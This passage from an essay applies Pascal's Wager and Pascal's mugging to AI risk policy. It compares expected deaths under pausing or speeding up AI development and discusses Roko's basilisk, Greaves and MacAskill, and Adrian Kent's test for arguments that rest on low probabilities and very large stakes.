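| Both pause, and each lowers its own risk by a quarter | 75% | 4.5% |

In this example, the careful company's pause raises the risk even though the company used the time well. The pause could have lowered the risk if the company had had a larger lead or a less careless rival. The example shows why someone who fears AI might refuse to pause alone but want an agreement that binds everyone.

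Extinction is now a possible outcome of both options. Multiplying the loss by ten, or counting 10¹⁶ future lives, changes every figure in the last column by the same factor and so does not change the ranking. In this example, only the pause's effect on the probability of extinction matters, and anyone who defends or attacks a pause on the grounds that nothing could be worse than extinction has left that effect out.

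### Wagers for building AI

A wager can also recommend building AI as fast as possible. The New Republic says that the founders of AI companies alternate between promising what Elon Musk calls "amazing abundance" and warning of the end of the world. Either claim can supply the enormous payoff that a Pascalian argument needs.

Roko's basilisk is the crudest example, with its threat of eternal torture for people who fail to help create the AI. Another version promises a reward instead. Someone could give all his savings to an AI start-up because its machine might one day make him blissful forever, and if the bliss is infinite, any positive probability would be enough to justify the gift. Both versions use infinite utilities and share the Wager's weaknesses, including the problem of rival gods, and the AI that rewards its builders is no more plausible than the one that punishes people for not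 helping.

A finite version deserves more attention. Suppose only superhuman AI could protect humanity from asteroids, plagues and nuclear war for the next billion years, and building it quickly raised the chance of reaching that future by a millionth of a percentage point. By Bostrom's arithmetic, building it quickly would then save 100 million expected lives, the same number he calculated for safety.

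A supporter of speed has to argue that waiting lowers the chance of ever reaching a good future with AI, because postponing a billion-year future by a year loses very little of it, as the figures for delay show. A war or an engineered plague might strike first, or a temporary ban might become permanent. People can compare the chance of these events with the chance that hurrying would lead to a loss of control. On Ord's figures, the nuclear and engineered-pandemic risks together come to less than 0.1% a year. Even if AI removed them completely, getting it a year earlier would avoid less than 0.1 percentage points of risk. On this count, hurrying would be a mistake if it raised the risk from AI itself by more than that.

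### When opposing dangers cancel

Stich replied to the doomsday argument against DNA research that abandoning the research could also lead to a catastrophe. A precautionary rule that forbids anything with *some* chance of ending humanity has the same defect when people apply it to AI. It forbids both building AI systems and delaying them, because a delay might leave us without a defence against a plague.

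The dangers on the two sides need not be equal. Rival gods cancel out in the standard Wager because their rewards are infinite. The losses from an AI catastrophe and from a delay are finite, so they cancel out only if probability times size is the same for both.

Hiller and Hasan's reply to the mugger works only where a remote possibility is matched by an equal one on the other side of the choice. They think that at least some remote risks to future people are matched in this way, and that those risks shouldn't govern our everyday decisions.

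Greaves and MacAskill similarly distinguish trivial choices from deliberate efforts. Going shopping today instead of tomorrow will change which people exist centuries from now, and one of them might become a tyrant. But you have no reason to think a tyrant is more likely if you shop on one day rather than the other, so you can ignore the possibility. Spending money on AI safety is different because it has an intended effect. They think it would be too pessimistic to insist that such work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire.

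That presumption is reasonable but weak. Greaves and MacAskill themselves observe that people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future might have tried to spread Christianity by violence and never thought of promoting science. People's intentions are some evidence of which way an effect will go, but weaker evidence the further off the effect is. Some past safety research may also have sped up the development of AI.

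Large stakes make the problem worse because a small error in probability can change the expected outcome by millions of lives. Suppose that slowing AI down has a 1.2% chance of preventing extinction and a 1% chance of causing it. The policy would then lower the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points and save about 16 million people now alive in expectation. If the chance of causing extinction is really 1.4%, an error of 0.4 points, the same policy would instead result in about 16 million expected deaths. Counting 10¹⁶ future lives would increase both the expected gain in the first case and the expected loss in the second.

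Evidence can at least bear on this difference. People can find out how far careless developers are behind careful ones, whether inspectors could detect a company that broke an agreement, and whether extra time has led to better methods of control in the past. They can also count the lives AI has saved in medicine so far. No one can gather similar evidence about a god who prefers atheists or a machine that tortures its creators.

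The physicist Adrian Kent suggests how to test arguments of this type in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*. In 2000 he criticised safety assessments for particle colliders, which some people feared might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. One upper bound on the probability of this was 2 in 100,000. Kent pointed out that this was hardly reassuring, because it allowed for about 100,000 expected deaths among people then alive, and something like 10¹³ counting future generations.

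But the bound was only an upper limit, so the true probability could have been zero. Kent now says that before we let such numbers influence us, we need a lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the impact, and a search for other hypotheses whose probability times impact is as high or higher. The lower bound stops people from treating "we can't rule it out" as an estimate. The upper bound stops people from raising the payoff whenever someone doubts the odds. The search would show whether any other hypotheses rival the mugger's claim.

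Kent's own proposal shows how demanding this is. He thinks physics beyond quantum theory might make computers, and therefore AI, far more powerful, and that people should look for it before AI systems find it. He gives some of the steps a probability of about 1%. He says even probabilities a thousand times smaller would justify the research, unless Pascal's mugging requires us to discount the impact. He admits that he has no definitive answers to the questions his test raises.

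For AI, the upper bound on the impact is easy to set if we count only people now alive, but there is no agreed bound if we count everyone who might follow. The lower bound is harder to set because it has to apply to the difference a policy makes, which could be negative. We can search for rivals with present methods. Using the tournament's forecasts up to 2050, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* values removing one hundredth of the nuclear risk at $21 billion, two and a half times the figure for AI. Someone who trusts those forecasts should put the next dollar into preventing nuclear war, unless reducing nuclear risk costs at least two and a half times as much as reducing AI risk by the same proportion.
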